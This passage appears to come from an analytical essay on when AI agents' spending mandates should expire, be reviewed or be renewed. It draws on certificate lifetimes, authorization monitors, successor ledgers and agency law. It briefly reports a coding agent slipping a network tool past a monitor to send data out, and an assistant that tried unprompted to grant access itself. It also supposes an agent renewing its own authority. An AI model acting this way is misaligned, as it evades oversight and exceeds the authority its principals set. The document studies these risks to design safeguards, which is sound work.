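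The Forum also explained why it would not rely on revocation alone. To learn that an authority has revoked a certificate, a browser may have to query a separate service, which can be slow or unreachable. Authorities also don't always revoke certificates on time. But a browser can read the expiry date from the certificate itself.

There is some evidence that shorter terms reduce the problem. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) estimated that cutting certificate lifetimes from 398 to 90 days would reduce outsiders' access to valid keys by 75%. The bakery formula gives 77%, because it makes the harm from staleness proportional to the term. The agreement supports that part of the formula for certificates, but whether it holds for an agent's mandate depends on who renews the mandate.

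Site owners have responded to short certificate terms by automating renewal. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, has issued 90-day certificates since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that it chose 90 days as short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. Let's Encrypt has since added an optional six-day certificate. It plans to cut the default to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, which advises against manual renewal.

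Software also renews well before the deadline, which leaves time to fix a failed renewal. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, so a 45-day certificate needs about 12 renewals a year. Certbot, a renewal program from the digital-rights group EFF, renews six-day certificates halfway through their life, or about every three days. A company with 500 sites would make about 6,000 renewals a year with 45-day certificates and 60,000 with six-day ones. The Forum expected this shift and counted better automation among the benefits of shorter terms.

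Certificate authorities are also automating the proof of control. Once Let's Encrypt has checked that a customer controls a domain, it relies on that check for 30 days, but by 2028 it will do so for only seven hours. Customers will have to prove control more often, and many find this the hardest part to automate. Let's Encrypt's *DNS-PERSIST-01* (2026) describes a method in which the domain's owner publishes a single record naming the authority and the customer's account. The record serves as a standing authorisation for new certificates and all later renewals.

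This has a security advantage, since the renewal software no longer needs permission to edit the domain's records. But the customer's one decision now allows an unlimited series of short-lived certificates, much as one signature in AgentBound allows a year of task delegations.

Automatic renewal is mostly harmless for certificates, because the authority needs to know only whether the applicant still controls the domain, which a computer can check. But a computer can't check whether Joan still wants her agent to buy funds. If a rule required her to renew every week, she would be tempted to write a script that approves the request or to click the button without reading. The agent's credentials can expire as often as engineers like, but the mandate should not come up for renewal more often than a person will actually review it.

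Stanford University notes in its guidance that certificates issued before 15 March 2026 keep their original, longer lifetimes, so a 398-day certificate issued on 14 March would last until April 2027. A law capping agents' mandates at one year would leave the same gap unless it also covered existing mandates, because anyone could grant a ten-year mandate the day before it took effect. The Forum spread its cuts over three years partly so that it could change course if unexpected problems appeared. A company could also shorten its agents' terms in stages and count the accidental lapses at each one.

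### Counting actions and money instead of days

A term in days limits how many actions an agent can take only if the agent works at a fairly steady pace. Suppose Joan's agent takes ten actions a day, and each one costs her $5 when the mandate is stale. That is the $50 a day used above, and a 63-day term covers about 630 actions. If a new version of the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, with the same harm from each, a stale mandate costs her $5,000 a day and the same term covers about 63,000 actions.

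Joan could respond by requiring renewal after every 632 actions, but the agent would reach that number in about 15 hours, so she would have to hold a $200 review more than once a day. By the formula, keeping either the old number of days or the old number of actions would cost her about $319 a day. The best term is 6.3 days, or about 6,300 actions, which costs about $63 a day. An agent that works 100 times as fast needs a term one-tenth as long, in which it takes ten times as many actions.

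This result depends on what makes the mandate stale. Joan's plans change at the pace of her own life, however fast the agent works, so her mandate needs some limit in days. Other changes come from the agent's own work, such as when its memory fills with old instructions or it signs up more and more suppliers. If the risk of staleness rises with each action rather than each day, the best limit is a fixed number of actions, which doesn't depend on the agent's speed. A mandate can combine the two limits and expire after 60 days or 5,000 actions, whichever comes first.

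Unlike the formula, which deals with average costs, a limit on total spending caps the worst case, at least for money. Joan's mandate allows contracts of up to $5,000 each but sets no total, so the agent could sign 20 in an afternoon and commit her to $100,000, all within its authority. If the mandate expired once the agent had committed $15,000, it would have to stop after three contracts of that size. The limit would also protect her against the one-off harm that a shorter term does little to prevent.

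Such limits work only if the system updates the count with each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that systems should authorize each action separately instead of trusting an agent broadly at the start. The check that compares a payment with Joan's rules could also add it to a running total. All copies of the agent and its helpers would have to share that total, because ten copies with separate $15,000 limits could spend $150,000.

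Joan would also have to decide what counts toward a limit. An agent could put 50 payments into one batch and record a single action, or send hundreds of harmless queries and use up its allowance before it pays the electricity bill. A contract should count at its full value when the agent signs it. If a twelve-month flour order at $400 a month counted only as each instalment fell due, the agent could sign dozens of such orders before the total reached $15,000. Spending limits also don't cover actions that cost nothing at the time, such as deleting records or sending an angry letter to a customer.

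Limits by count are less predictable than dates. Joan can put a renewal date in her diary, but a rise in flour prices might use up the budget while she is on holiday. An outsider could deliberately trigger the expiry by sending the agent hundreds of trivial requests. Joan could tell the flour merchant about a fixed end date at the outset, but he can't know how much of a budget is left unless he can check before each contract.

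## Renewal triggered by a change in the agent or its task

A limit on days, actions or money applies regardless of what happens to the agent in the meantime. Wee gives the example of a company whose purchasing agent may place orders of up to £50,000 each with approved suppliers. At first, the agent checks a live supplier register just before each order. A later update, meant to reduce delays, makes it rely on the approval status it stored when each supplier first signed up. The update passes technical review. Months later, a supplier fails a due diligence check and the company removes it from the register, but the agent still places a £40,000 order with it.

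The agent's authority had depended on a check of the register before each order, and the update removed that check months before the order in question. In Wee's view, the mandate should have come back for review at the time of the update. No end date had passed by the time of the order, and an annual renewal might have come too late. A reviewer who looked only at spending would have seen nothing wrong, because the order was £10,000 under the limit.

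### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models when a change should reopen a mandate. The user sets a ceiling, B, the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the grant, such as paying a bill or signing a contract. The user also sets a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that leave the grant in force. Only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling or the list.

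Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can rise and fall. The software proposes a set of permissions, and a monitor outside the agent's control cuts the proposal down to the part that overlaps with B:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

Suppose Joan's ceiling covers bill payments and supplier contracts of up to $5,000, and she starts the agent on bills alone. After a good first month, the software proposes adding contracts of up to $8,000. The monitor can allow contracts only up to $5,000. Cutting the agent's authority needs no justification, but adding to it or swapping one permission for another requires whatever evidence the grant specifies, such as a run of payments without errors. The agent may be able to produce that evidence itself, but even false evidence can't raise its authority above Joan's ceiling.

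The monitor also compares every change since the start of the grant with the list. If a change isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next consequential action, even if all the agent's permissions still lie within B. For example, if Joan's list didn't allow the vendor to switch to another company's language model, a switch would suspend the grant even though the new model could do nothing that the old one couldn't. Joan agreed to let the system sign contracts for her with the old model and hasn't yet decided whether to let it do so with the new one.

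Zhang and Zhang prove a "non-amplification" theorem, which holds that no change to an agent can extend its effects beyond the ceilings that users have issued. The proof is a chain in which each item lies within the next:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ B

The chain holds under four assumptions:

- Every consequential action passes through the monitor.
- The effects that the monitor attributes to a request include everything the action really does.
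- All active authority, including any that the agent passes to a helper, stays within a ceiling that the user issued.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

The second assumption is hard to guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, a coding agent has permission to run tests on its own machine. It acquires a network tool without the monitor detecting it, then sends the test output to an outside server. The monitor receives a request for a local test and approves it, and the agent can repeat this any number of times.

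Even if all four assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't establish that an action serves the user or that the user would accept the changed agent. It also doesn't rule out harm from combinations of permitted effects. If Joan's agent may read her bank balance and may email the mill, it could tell the mill how much she can afford to pay for flour.

The theorem's value depends on how the user defines B. In Wee's example, B might cover orders of up to £50,000 with any supplier the agent has recorded as approved. The £40,000 order then lies within B, and only the list of permitted changes can stop it. But if B covers only suppliers on the register at the time of the order, and the monitor checks the register directly, the monitor will refuse the order whatever the update did to the agent. Moving a safeguard out of the agent is therefore safer than relying on someone to notice that an update has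 removed it.

The paper presents a formal model and reports no measurements, so it does not show how often grants go out of date in practice or how often such a monitor would interrupt harmless work.

### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can undermine a grant into six overlapping classes. The table applies them to Joan's agent.

| Class | Example for Joan's agent | Typical response |
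|---|---|---|
| Control state | The vendor replaces the language model or rewrites the agent's instructions | Test the agent again, and continue only if the list allows that kind of change |
| Capability | The agent gains a connection to a lender and could borrow in Joan's name | Recalculate its authority, then reduce it or ask Joan for a limited new grant |
| Delegation | The agent starts a helper to negotiate with mills | Give the helper only the authority it needs for that job |
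| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting a flour contract to signing it | Require separate permission for the new phase |
| Trust context | A merchant's email asks for payment on delivery, and the agent saves this as a rule for all suppliers | Record where the rule came from, and review it before large payments |
| Enforcement | The bank stops asking Joan to approve payments to new payees | Stop until someone with higher authority than the agent approves the change |

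A change of task or phase is easy to overlook because the agent may stay the same. When Joan's agent goes from drafting a contract to signing it, its model, tools and memory needn't change, but it can now commit her money. A monitor that checks only for software updates would miss this change.

The email in the table is harmless if the agent reads it once and pays that merchant on delivery. But if the agent saves the request as a rule, it matters for the mandate, because an outsider has then set how the agent pays everyone else.

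The update in Wee's example was both a control-state change, because it changed how the agent chose its actions, and an enforcement change, because it removed a check. A control-state change usually leads to another test, and the update had already passed technical review. Treating it as an enforcement change would have stopped the agent until someone with higher authority approved the update. When a change fits two classes, the company should apply the stricter response.

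Wee proposes a simpler procedure for businesses. The mandate record lists the safeguards on which the agent's authority depends, and any change that affects one of them goes to the mandate's owner before release. The owner, usually the budget holder, then decides whether the mandate should continue, much as a sponsor would. Security patches and model updates that pass the same evaluations as before can go ahead without this step. The owner must reconsider the mandate if a change removes the supplier check, widens access to payments, alters the purchasing objective or hands purchasing decisions to another agent.

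This is harder for Joan, because her vendor makes the changes. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a provider's changes to its model may be hidden from the monitor. Joan would need a contract that requires the vendor to tell her about its changes, or some would never trigger a review.

### Which version to compare with

The strictest rule would end the mandate whenever the software changed at all. A computer can test for this with a hash, a short code calculated from the agent's files that changes if any part of them does. But an agent that remembers its work changes constantly. If the hash covered its memory, and Joan's agent saved a note after each of its ten daily actions, her mandate would end ten times a day, and renewing it at $200 a review would cost her $2,000 a day.

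In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared several rules on 32 constructed cases, 14 legitimate and 18 violations. The exact-match rule refused all 32, including legitimate successors that only gave up permissions. Another rule, which let authority continue as long as the agent's session stayed open, accepted all 32. The researchers wrote both the cases and the simplified rules, so the scores illustrate how the rules differ and don't measure any real product.

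A company that instead compared only the agent's list of tools might have missed the update in Wee's example, because the register tool could have stayed on the list after the agent stopped using it before each order.

Companies often judge each release against the one before it. Wee warns that the baseline then drifts with the technology. Suppose the purchasing agent loses its live check over three releases. The first release checks the register once a day, the second once a week, and the third only when a supplier signs up. Each reviewer sees a small change that saves time. The loss of the safeguard is obvious only to someone who compares the third release with the version the company originally approved.

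Wee therefore recommends a dated mandate record that names the approved version. Release reviewers usually assess whether a release is fit to deploy, but the mandate's owner has to determine how much commercial discretion the company wants to give the system, and should do so by reference to the version originally approved.

Zhang and Zhang's monitor checks every change since the grant began, but only to see whether each is of a permitted kind. If the list allowed changes to the ordering workflow, all three releases would pass. The paper describes a related problem, "compositional drift", in which changes that are harmless alone combine to widen what an agent can do. Joan's list might let the agent add new suppliers to its address book and let the vendor drop the confirmation step for suppliers already in it. Together, these changes would let the agent pay anyone. The paper leaves the problem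 open, but suggests that before each action the monitor estimate everything the agent could now do, erring on the high side.

### Successors, copies and rollbacks

An update often creates a new agent that runs alongside the old one for a while. The vendor may also keep several copies or go back to an earlier version. Zhu and Wang take up a question that Zhang and Zhang don't work out, which is how revocation should pass from one generation of an agent to the next. They start with an agent that is allowed to spend up to 100 units and produces two successors. Each successor is harmless and would pass a check on its own, but if both inherit the full grant, together they can spend 200 units.

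In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a ledger outside the agents' control records who holds what authority. A new version takes over in four steps:

1. The new version runs in isolation, without authority.
2. A certifier independent of whoever proposed the new version approves it.
3. The ledger reserves some or all of the old version's remaining authority for the new one. From then on, the old version can't start any new consequential action.
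4. In a single transaction, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one.

The single transaction matters because a crash between two separate steps could leave both versions able to spend. Zhu and Wang interrupted their prototype at 16 points during a handover. It recovered to the state before the handover 12 times and to the state after it four times, with exactly one version active each time.

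An agent's successor can inherit only the unspent part of its limit. In one test, the old version had spent 90 of its 100 units, so the new one could spend ten. When an agent splits into copies, the ledger retires the original and divides the remainder between them. Suppose Joan has set a total limit of $15,000 and her agent has already committed $6,000. If the vendor splits the agent in two, the copies have at most $9,000 between them. The prototype also gives each permission to only one copy, so the two couldn't both sign contracts.

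Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, a version that the vendor restores in a rollback counts as a new agent and needs fresh certification, even though Joan once accepted it. The rollback does not restore money already spent or any authority that Joan has since revoked.

If Joan revokes an agent's authority, all its descendants lose theirs too, including a copy that was offline at the time. The copy may not have received notice of the revocation, but the ledger checks its whole line of descent before its next consequential action. The copy can continue only if someone outside that line grants it new authority.

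The prototype's budgets count actions and tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The days left in a term should pass to a successor in the same way. If every update started a new one-year term and the vendor updated the agent monthly, Joan's mandate would never expire. A version installed 40 days into a 63-day term should therefore inherit 23 days.

Certifying a successor version may be enough to carry Joan's existing mandate over to it, but it doesn't renew the mandate and shouldn't extend its term. Zhu and Wang require the certifier to be independent but not always to be a person. Their ledger checks who approved a version but not whether the approval was sound, and the prototype doesn't authenticate the certifier.

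A simpler rule, which checked each successor separately against a fixed ceiling, classified 29 of the 32 cases correctly. It missed one case of copying and two of inherited authority. The ledger is therefore most useful for agents that multiply or leave descendants running.

### Two legal parallels

Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, the rule Kolt describes, a human agent's authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces section 3.06, which lists this as one of several ways authority can end. The principal's death and loss of capacity are separate grounds.

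The changed-circumstances rule can cover events that nobody foresaw. A human buyer who learned that the company had stopped checking its supplier register would have reason to ask whether the £50,000 limit still applied. But the rule depends on the agent noticing the change and understanding its importance. The update changed the purchasing agent's normal procedure, so the agent might not recognise the order as unusual. A court could decide later what a reasonable agent would have concluded, but by then the company would have placed the order and might have to pay under apparent authority.

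The EU AI Act has a rule that a company can apply before it releases a change. Under Article 43(4), in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system that has already undergone a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, must undergo a new one after a "substantial modification". This includes any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change of intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*.

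The rule has an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to how they work don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This resembles Zhang and Zhang's list, in that the original approval covers changes anticipated at the time and other changes may reopen it.

As Wee notes, the Act's rule governs regulatory conformity, so it doesn't determine whether a business still wants an agent to spend its money. A purchasing agent probably wouldn't be high-risk under the Act anyway. The rule also lets the provider define the expected changes, and the provider has an interest in defining them broadly. For a mandate, the principal should have the final say over the list of expected changes, because the principal bears the loss if it is too broad.

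A mandate could combine parts of both rules. Joan could list the changes her agent may undergo without her approval, and also instruct it to stop and ask if anything else suggests that she would object. The instruction might help with a change she didn't foresee, although she couldn't count on the agent to recognise it.

### Authority that follows current evidence

A change that isn't on Joan's list suspends her mandate until she acts. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a more gradual response. Here too, the principal sets the agent's maximum authority, but software keeps recalculating how much of it the current evidence supports. The agent's authority shrinks when that evidence weakens and can recover when it strengthens again.

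Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluation assumed a certain range of market volatility. During a severe market disruption, the evaluation is still valid but no longer describes the market the agent is trading in. The software might then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each trade or let the agent only make recommendations, even though the agent hasn't changed and nobody has edited its permissions.

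The system must also handle actions it has approved but not yet carried out. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, called an epoch. Suppose the system approves and queues an order under epoch 41. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the trading limit and starts epoch 42. The gateway then rejects the order because it carries the old number, and the agent has to seek approval again under the new limit.

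In Wee's example, the evidence for the £50,000 limit might include tests of an agent that checked the live register. Those tests would no longer apply after the update, so the software could cut the agent's limit straight away. But this would work only if someone had recorded that the tests depended on the live check and the software detected that the update had removed it.

Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the closest earlier design, including the fixed ceiling and the use of evidence to expand authority beneath it. The main difference is that Zhang and Zhang test whether a grant survives a change, whereas Shajari recalculates the agent's authority without a separate survival test. That may cause fewer interruptions, but it also means that a vendor could replace Joan's agent with a very different one without anyone having to ask her, provided the new evidence was good enough.

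Shajari tested the design in controlled scenarios with a trading agent and a simulated broker. These tests don't establish that the system would prevent harm in other domains. Shajari also accepts that writing a requirement into the system doesn't guarantee protection if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it.

Software can't reliably observe Joan's wishes. When she decides to sell the bakery, the agent's tests remain valid, its tools work and its payments are correct, so the evidence would still support its full authority. The same would be true after her death unless someone reported it.

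With a fixed renewal date, Joan would review both events by the end of the term. But under a 63-day term, she would wait about a month on average to review a sudden change, such as the removal of a safeguard, and an agent can place many orders in that time. A change trigger could stop the agent before its next order.

Joan needs both, but each trigger that calls for a review adds to her costs. Suppose her list immediately caught half the ways her mandate goes stale. By the term-length formula, her best term would rise from 63 to 89 days and she would save about $1.85 a day, enough to pay for one extra $200 review every 108 days. A list that called for a review after every minor update would cost more than it saved.

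Shajari's system could also include a fixed expiry date by treating Joan's last renewal as evidence that stays valid for a limited time. After 63 days, that evidence would lapse and the agent's authority would fall to zero, however well the agent had performed. Later test results should not restore that authority without a new decision from Joan. If she died on the third day of the term, the agent could still act for up to 60 more days.

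## Who may renew, and what happens when that person dies

Joan has died by the time the renewal notice arrives at the end of those 60 days. Her sister knows the passcode to her phone, and the agent has access to her email and could open the notice itself. Her executor doesn't know the agent exists. Unless the scheme specifies who may renew and checks that this person is the one answering, the sister or the agent could renew Joan's mandate after her death.

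### How death and incapacity affect a human agent

In *Weber v. Bridgman* (New York, 1889), Weber had given Hartwig a power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act for another. Hartwig used it after Weber died. The court held that Weber's death had ended Hartwig's authority and that Hartwig's act was void, even though Bridgman, who was dealing with Hartwig, had no notice of the death.

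Under later rules, the principal's death still ends the agent's authority, but the rules on notice are less strict. Section 120 of the Restatement (Second), quoted in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, kept the strict rule that death ends authority even without notice, with some exceptions. Under section 3.07 of the Restatement (Third), death ends an agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. This fits the definition of actual authority that Open Casebook reproduces, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes. Many statutes protect outsiders who deal with the agent in good faith before they learn of the death.

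Ordinary authority may also end when the principal loses mental capacity. Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023) lists incapacity to contract alongside death. Section 122 of the Restatement (Second) gave incapacity the same effect as death, but only "during the period of incapacity", which is closer to suspending authority than ending it.

Traditionally, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity, just when the principal most needed help. Legislatures therefore created the durable power of attorney, which survives incapacity but not death. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, a power is durable unless the document says otherwise. England and Wales have a similar instrument, the lasting power of attorney. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires this instrument to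 be registered with a public office before anyone can use it.

Ohio's law on ending powers of attorney, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, has no default sunset, and an agent's authority continues "notwithstanding a lapse of time" unless the document sets a limit. The authority ends if the principal revokes it or if the agent dies, resigns or becomes incapacitated. Unless the document says otherwise, it also ends if someone files to end a marriage between the two. The divorce rule covers one common way a mandate becomes outdated. For most others, Ohio relies on the principal to revoke the authority, or on the human agent's death or resignation to end it.

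### Why these rules don't transfer directly to software

DeMott views agentic AI as an instrumentality, which matches a comment in the Restatement (Third) that Kolt quotes. Under that comment, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and is "at present" an instrumentality of the people who use it. Kleinberger's agency law textbook (2011) takes the same position. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for problems such as loyalty and hidden information, and does not examine whether it legally applies to AI agents. Kolt also notes that some scholars disagree and would apply more of the doctrine as a system becomes more autonomous.

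On DeMott's view, Joan's software is a tool, so there is no agency relationship for her death to end. Once she dies, nobody with authority is using it. The result is the same as in *Weber v. Bridgman*, but this view provides no way to make the tool stop. Under Kolt's approach, the purpose of the rule on death is still useful, but software might not respond to news of Joan's death as a bookkeeper would.

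The bank can fill part of that gap. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that core features of software engineering address several concerns of agency law, arguably more strongly than legal discipline of a human agent does. They point particularly to the separation between a client, which makes requests, and a server, which answers them. If the bank's server has recorded Joan's death, it can refuse a payment regardless of what her agent has inferred.

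Durable powers are still useful when they are given to a person rather than to the software. Joan can give her sister a durable power that includes renewing the software's mandate. If Joan then loses capacity, her sister is a human agent with legal duties, and the software is a tool her sister has decided to keep using. Calling the software's own mandate "durable" would achieve much less, because only the software would be left to exercise judgment.

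### Checking the person who renews

A valid renewal has to come from someone who is alive, is the right person, has the capacity to decide and is acting freely.

An agent makes the usual signs of life unreliable. A bank might take regular logins and payments as evidence that Joan is alive, but her agent will continue both after she dies. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant that was built to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried within seconds to grant the access itself, although nobody had told it to. An agent whose renewal notice has gone unanswered also faces a deadline and an absent owner, and it might renew its own authority.

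The article concludes that if an agent can click its own approve button, the record of approval means nothing. It accepts a signed-in session for routine requests, but for riskier ones it calls for something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login credential stored on the person's device) or a biometric check that a live person is in front of the camera. Renewing an agent's authority over Joan's savings for another term should count as risky.

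These checks are weaker at confirming who the person is and whether they are still entitled to renew. A passkey shows that somebody unlocked the device, and Joan's sister can do that with the passcode. A face scan would reject her, but it would still accept a former husband whom Joan named as a renewer before their divorce. In the Biometric Update design, the system rechecks the approver's authority just before it grants access. A renewal system could likewise check the current list of renewers instead of the one Joan signed at the start.

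A face scan also doesn't show what the person agreed to. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes an employee who approves a machinery purchase with a scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address, neither of which she has approved. Tsipursky would tie each approval to the transaction on the screen and cancel the approval if the terms change materially.

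He also warns against treating a biometric match as standing permission for whatever the agent decides next. A renewal is a standing permission, so Joan's screen would need to show its limits: each power, the spending caps, the end date and any changes since the last renewal. The signed record should contain that text, though it wouldn't prove that she understood what she was shown.

Capacity is harder to test remotely. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so Joan might have capacity to reconfirm a mandate to pay her bills but not to renew one to trade her savings. A system could ask her to explain in her own words what the agent does and why she wants to keep it. But the agent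 could draft her answer, and someone with early dementia may do well in the morning and badly that afternoon.

Testing everyone's capacity at every renewal would also be wrong, because the Act presumes capacity and doesn't treat an unwise decision as proof that someone lacks it. A system that rejected renewals because the spending limit looked foolish would overrule competent people. It makes more sense to assess capacity when Joan first grants the mandate, when she greatly widens it, or when a doctor or relative raises a specific concern.

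English law also has a model for checking that a person is acting freely. When someone makes a lasting power of attorney, an independent "certificate provider" must confirm that they understand it and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to get them to sign. One conversation can therefore provide evidence of both capacity and freedom. The check can fail if the pressure begins later, or if the relative applying it chose the certificate provider. A face scan can't detect a relative standing behind the phone. A private call, and a delay of a few days before a renewal of wide powers takes effect, would give Joan a chance to object.

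### What pension certificates can and can't prove

Some pension systems make payment depend on periodic proof that the recipient is alive. Pensioners of India's central government submit a life certificate every year, and many now do it online with a fingerprint, iris or face check. Britain sends some pensioners who live abroad a form that a witness must sign, and may suspend the pension if the form isn't returned.

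The fraud these checks are meant to stop can last for decades. In 2010, officials in Tokyo found that Sogen Kato, listed as the city's oldest man at 111, had been dead for about three decades while his family drew pension money. Relatives had turned away officials who asked to see him. A face-to-face check might have exposed the fraud, but an annual form would not have, because the family could have filled it in themselves.

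The number of suspended pensions doesn't show how much fraud a certificate prevents. It includes the pensions of people who have died and of living people who were in hospital, had moved house or had fingerprints too worn for the scanner. To tell them apart, an agency has to trace each case and count confirmed deaths separately from restored pensions.

Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 pensioners die in a year and ordinary death records catch 95% of those deaths. The life certificate can then catch the other 150. If 1% of the 97,000 living pensioners miss the deadline, the scheme also cuts off 970 of them, more than six for every death the records missed. Reminders that halved the missed deadlines would prevent 485 of those cutoffs.

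Joan's silence is a good reason to let her mandate expire, but it is poor evidence that she has died. The system should wait for a death certificate or an official record before it notifies her executor or hands over her accounts.

Since 2023, Brazil's social security institute has looked for signs of life in other official records before asking pensioners to prove they are alive. The same approach would spare living principals a good deal of trouble, but the evidence has to come from something an agent can't do. A vaccination in a clinic would be good evidence that Joan is alive, unlike an online tax return that her agent could file.

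A life certificate also proves much less than a renewal requires. It shows that the right pensioner was alive on a certain day, but not that they understood anything or wanted anything to continue. Proof of life may be enough to continue a payment the pensioner is already legally owed.

### Renewal during incapacity

Suppose Joan has a stroke in March and can't follow a conversation about money until June. Her agent's mandate comes up for renewal in April. She is alive and a face scan would identify her, but she isn't able to decide whether to renew it.

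A court could appoint a guardian, called a conservator or deputy in some places, to manage her affairs. The guardian would have clear legal authority and answer to the court, so this is the best protection for someone with no trusted relatives. But the court may not appoint anyone by April, and a guardian who has never seen the bakery's accounts may renew whatever is already in place.

A co-renewer whom Joan chose in advance can act sooner. If Joan's sister holds a durable power that covers the agent, the sister can review the agent the day after the stroke. She knows that Joan planned to sell the bakery, information the agent lacks. But she may have her own interest in the money, or may claim that Joan has lost capacity when Joan has merely disagreed with her. The Uniform Act lets the principal choose who decides whether she is incapacitated, and otherwise generally relies on a doctor's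 written finding. A renewal system should require similar evidence before it lets a co-renewer act in Joan's place.

Her sister also can't pass on more authority than she has. If her sister's power covers bank accounts but not the business, she can renew the bill payments but must let the supplier contracts expire. If a court later appoints a guardian, under the Uniform Act her sister's power stays in force unless the court limits or ends it, and she is accountable to the guardian as well as to Joan. The system would need to give the court's order priority over her sister's approval.

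Joan might prefer to leave an instruction: "If I lose capacity, keep renewing the agent until I recover." There is a serious argument for honouring it, because she made the choice while competent, as people do when they grant a durable power of attorney. Refusing could leave her relying on a relative she trusts less than the software.

But a durable power gives a living person the authority to respond to what happens next, which Joan's instruction would not do. If the stroke left her needing expensive care, the agent might keep locking up her savings in funds, and each renewal would correctly follow what she wrote when she was well. An earlier instruction should therefore be able to name the renewer, narrow the agent's powers and guide the decision to renew, but it should not count as that decision.

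The suspension in the Restatement (Second) suggests that the renewals by Joan's sister should be short, and that Joan, once she recovers, should review the mandate in June instead of inheriting another full term chosen by someone else.

### One renewer, a successor or a quorum

Joan could keep renewal to herself, name her sister as a successor who acts only when Joan can't, or require several people to agree. The figures below are invented. Each person has a 5% chance of being unavailable on the renewal date. When available, each approves every mandate Joan still wants and mistakenly approves 30% of those she no longer wants. I assume their absences and mistakes are independent.

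| Who can renew | Chance that a wanted mandate lapses | Chance that a stale mandate continues |
|---|---|---|
| Joan alone | 5% | 28.5% |
| Her sister, only if Joan is unavailable | 0.25% | 29.9% |
| Either of them | 0.25% | 48.9% |
| Both of them together | 9.75% | 8.1% |
| Any two of three people | 0.7% | 19.7% |

(In the second row, Joan decides whenever she is available.)

If only Joan can renew her agent's mandate, everyone knows who is responsible, but the mandate stops if she is in hospital when renewal is due. Naming her sister as successor nearly removes that risk and adds few bad renewals, provided the system can detect whether Joan is unavailable, which it may not be able to do. If Joan ignores the notice because she wants the mandate to end, and the system treats her silence as absence, her sister could renew it against her wishes. Joan therefore needs a way to record a refusal,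 and her sister should have to show why Joan can't act.

Letting either of two people renew an agent's authority is the most dangerous arrangement, because an agent refused by one can apply to the other. It protects against lapses as well as naming a successor does, but it allows far more outdated mandates to be renewed.

A quorum protects against one careless, corrupt or coerced person, but it costs more. If all three members do a full $200 review, the best term under the term-length formula rises from 63 days to about 110, so a stale mandate runs for longer. The members may also copy one another, so the benefit is probably smaller than the table shows. If one of the three dies and the rule still requires two approvals, both survivors must approve, and the risk of an accidental lapse rises from 0.7% to 9.75%.

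Laws on powers of attorney differ on whether people appointed together can act alone. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, each can act alone unless the document provides otherwise. In England and Wales, they must act together unless it provides otherwise, and if one dies and no replacement was named, the joint appointment generally ends. English law allows the person making the power to name replacements but doesn't allow the people they appoint to choose their own successors. A mandate should apply the same ban on choosing successors to everyone who can renew it, and above all to the AI agent.

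A successor with a narrow right to step in seems best for most households. A quorum is worth the trouble when large sums are involved or when the likely successor also stands to inherit.

### Why companies find the rule easier to satisfy

When an employee dies, the company nearly always has someone else who can renew an agent's authority, but renewal is a weaker check when that person has little at stake. Joan has her own money at stake when she renews. A manager who inherits an agent from a former colleague may lose nothing by approving it, and may get complaints if it stops.

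According to an article abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), non-human legal persons such as companies have operated for two thousand years through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. A sponsor could fill that role for an agent, but only if the sponsor is an identifiable person who knows about the job.

Microsoft requires at least one sponsor when a company creates an agent identity in Entra, but the sponsor can be a group, and every member then has sponsor rights. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups. When that many people can make the decision, each can reasonably assume that another has read the log.

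Some of the permitted groups are dynamic, meaning software adds and removes members by a rule, such as which department they work in. An employee who transfers into credit control could become a sponsor of the mill's invoicing agent without anyone choosing them. A program that creates an agent with no user involved must also name the sponsor, and Microsoft's rules include no step for that person to accept the role. Sponsors can also change an agent's other sponsors, so Tom could pass the job to a colleague on his last afternoon.

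Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens after an agent's sponsor leaves. Its overview says the sponsor's manager takes over automatically, so "there's always a human user accountable" for the agent. But in April 2026, its page on sponsor tasks listed only two, an email to the manager and an email to any co-sponsors. By May, Microsoft had added a third task that transfers sponsorship, but an administrator has to select it when setting up a workflow for staff who move or leave.

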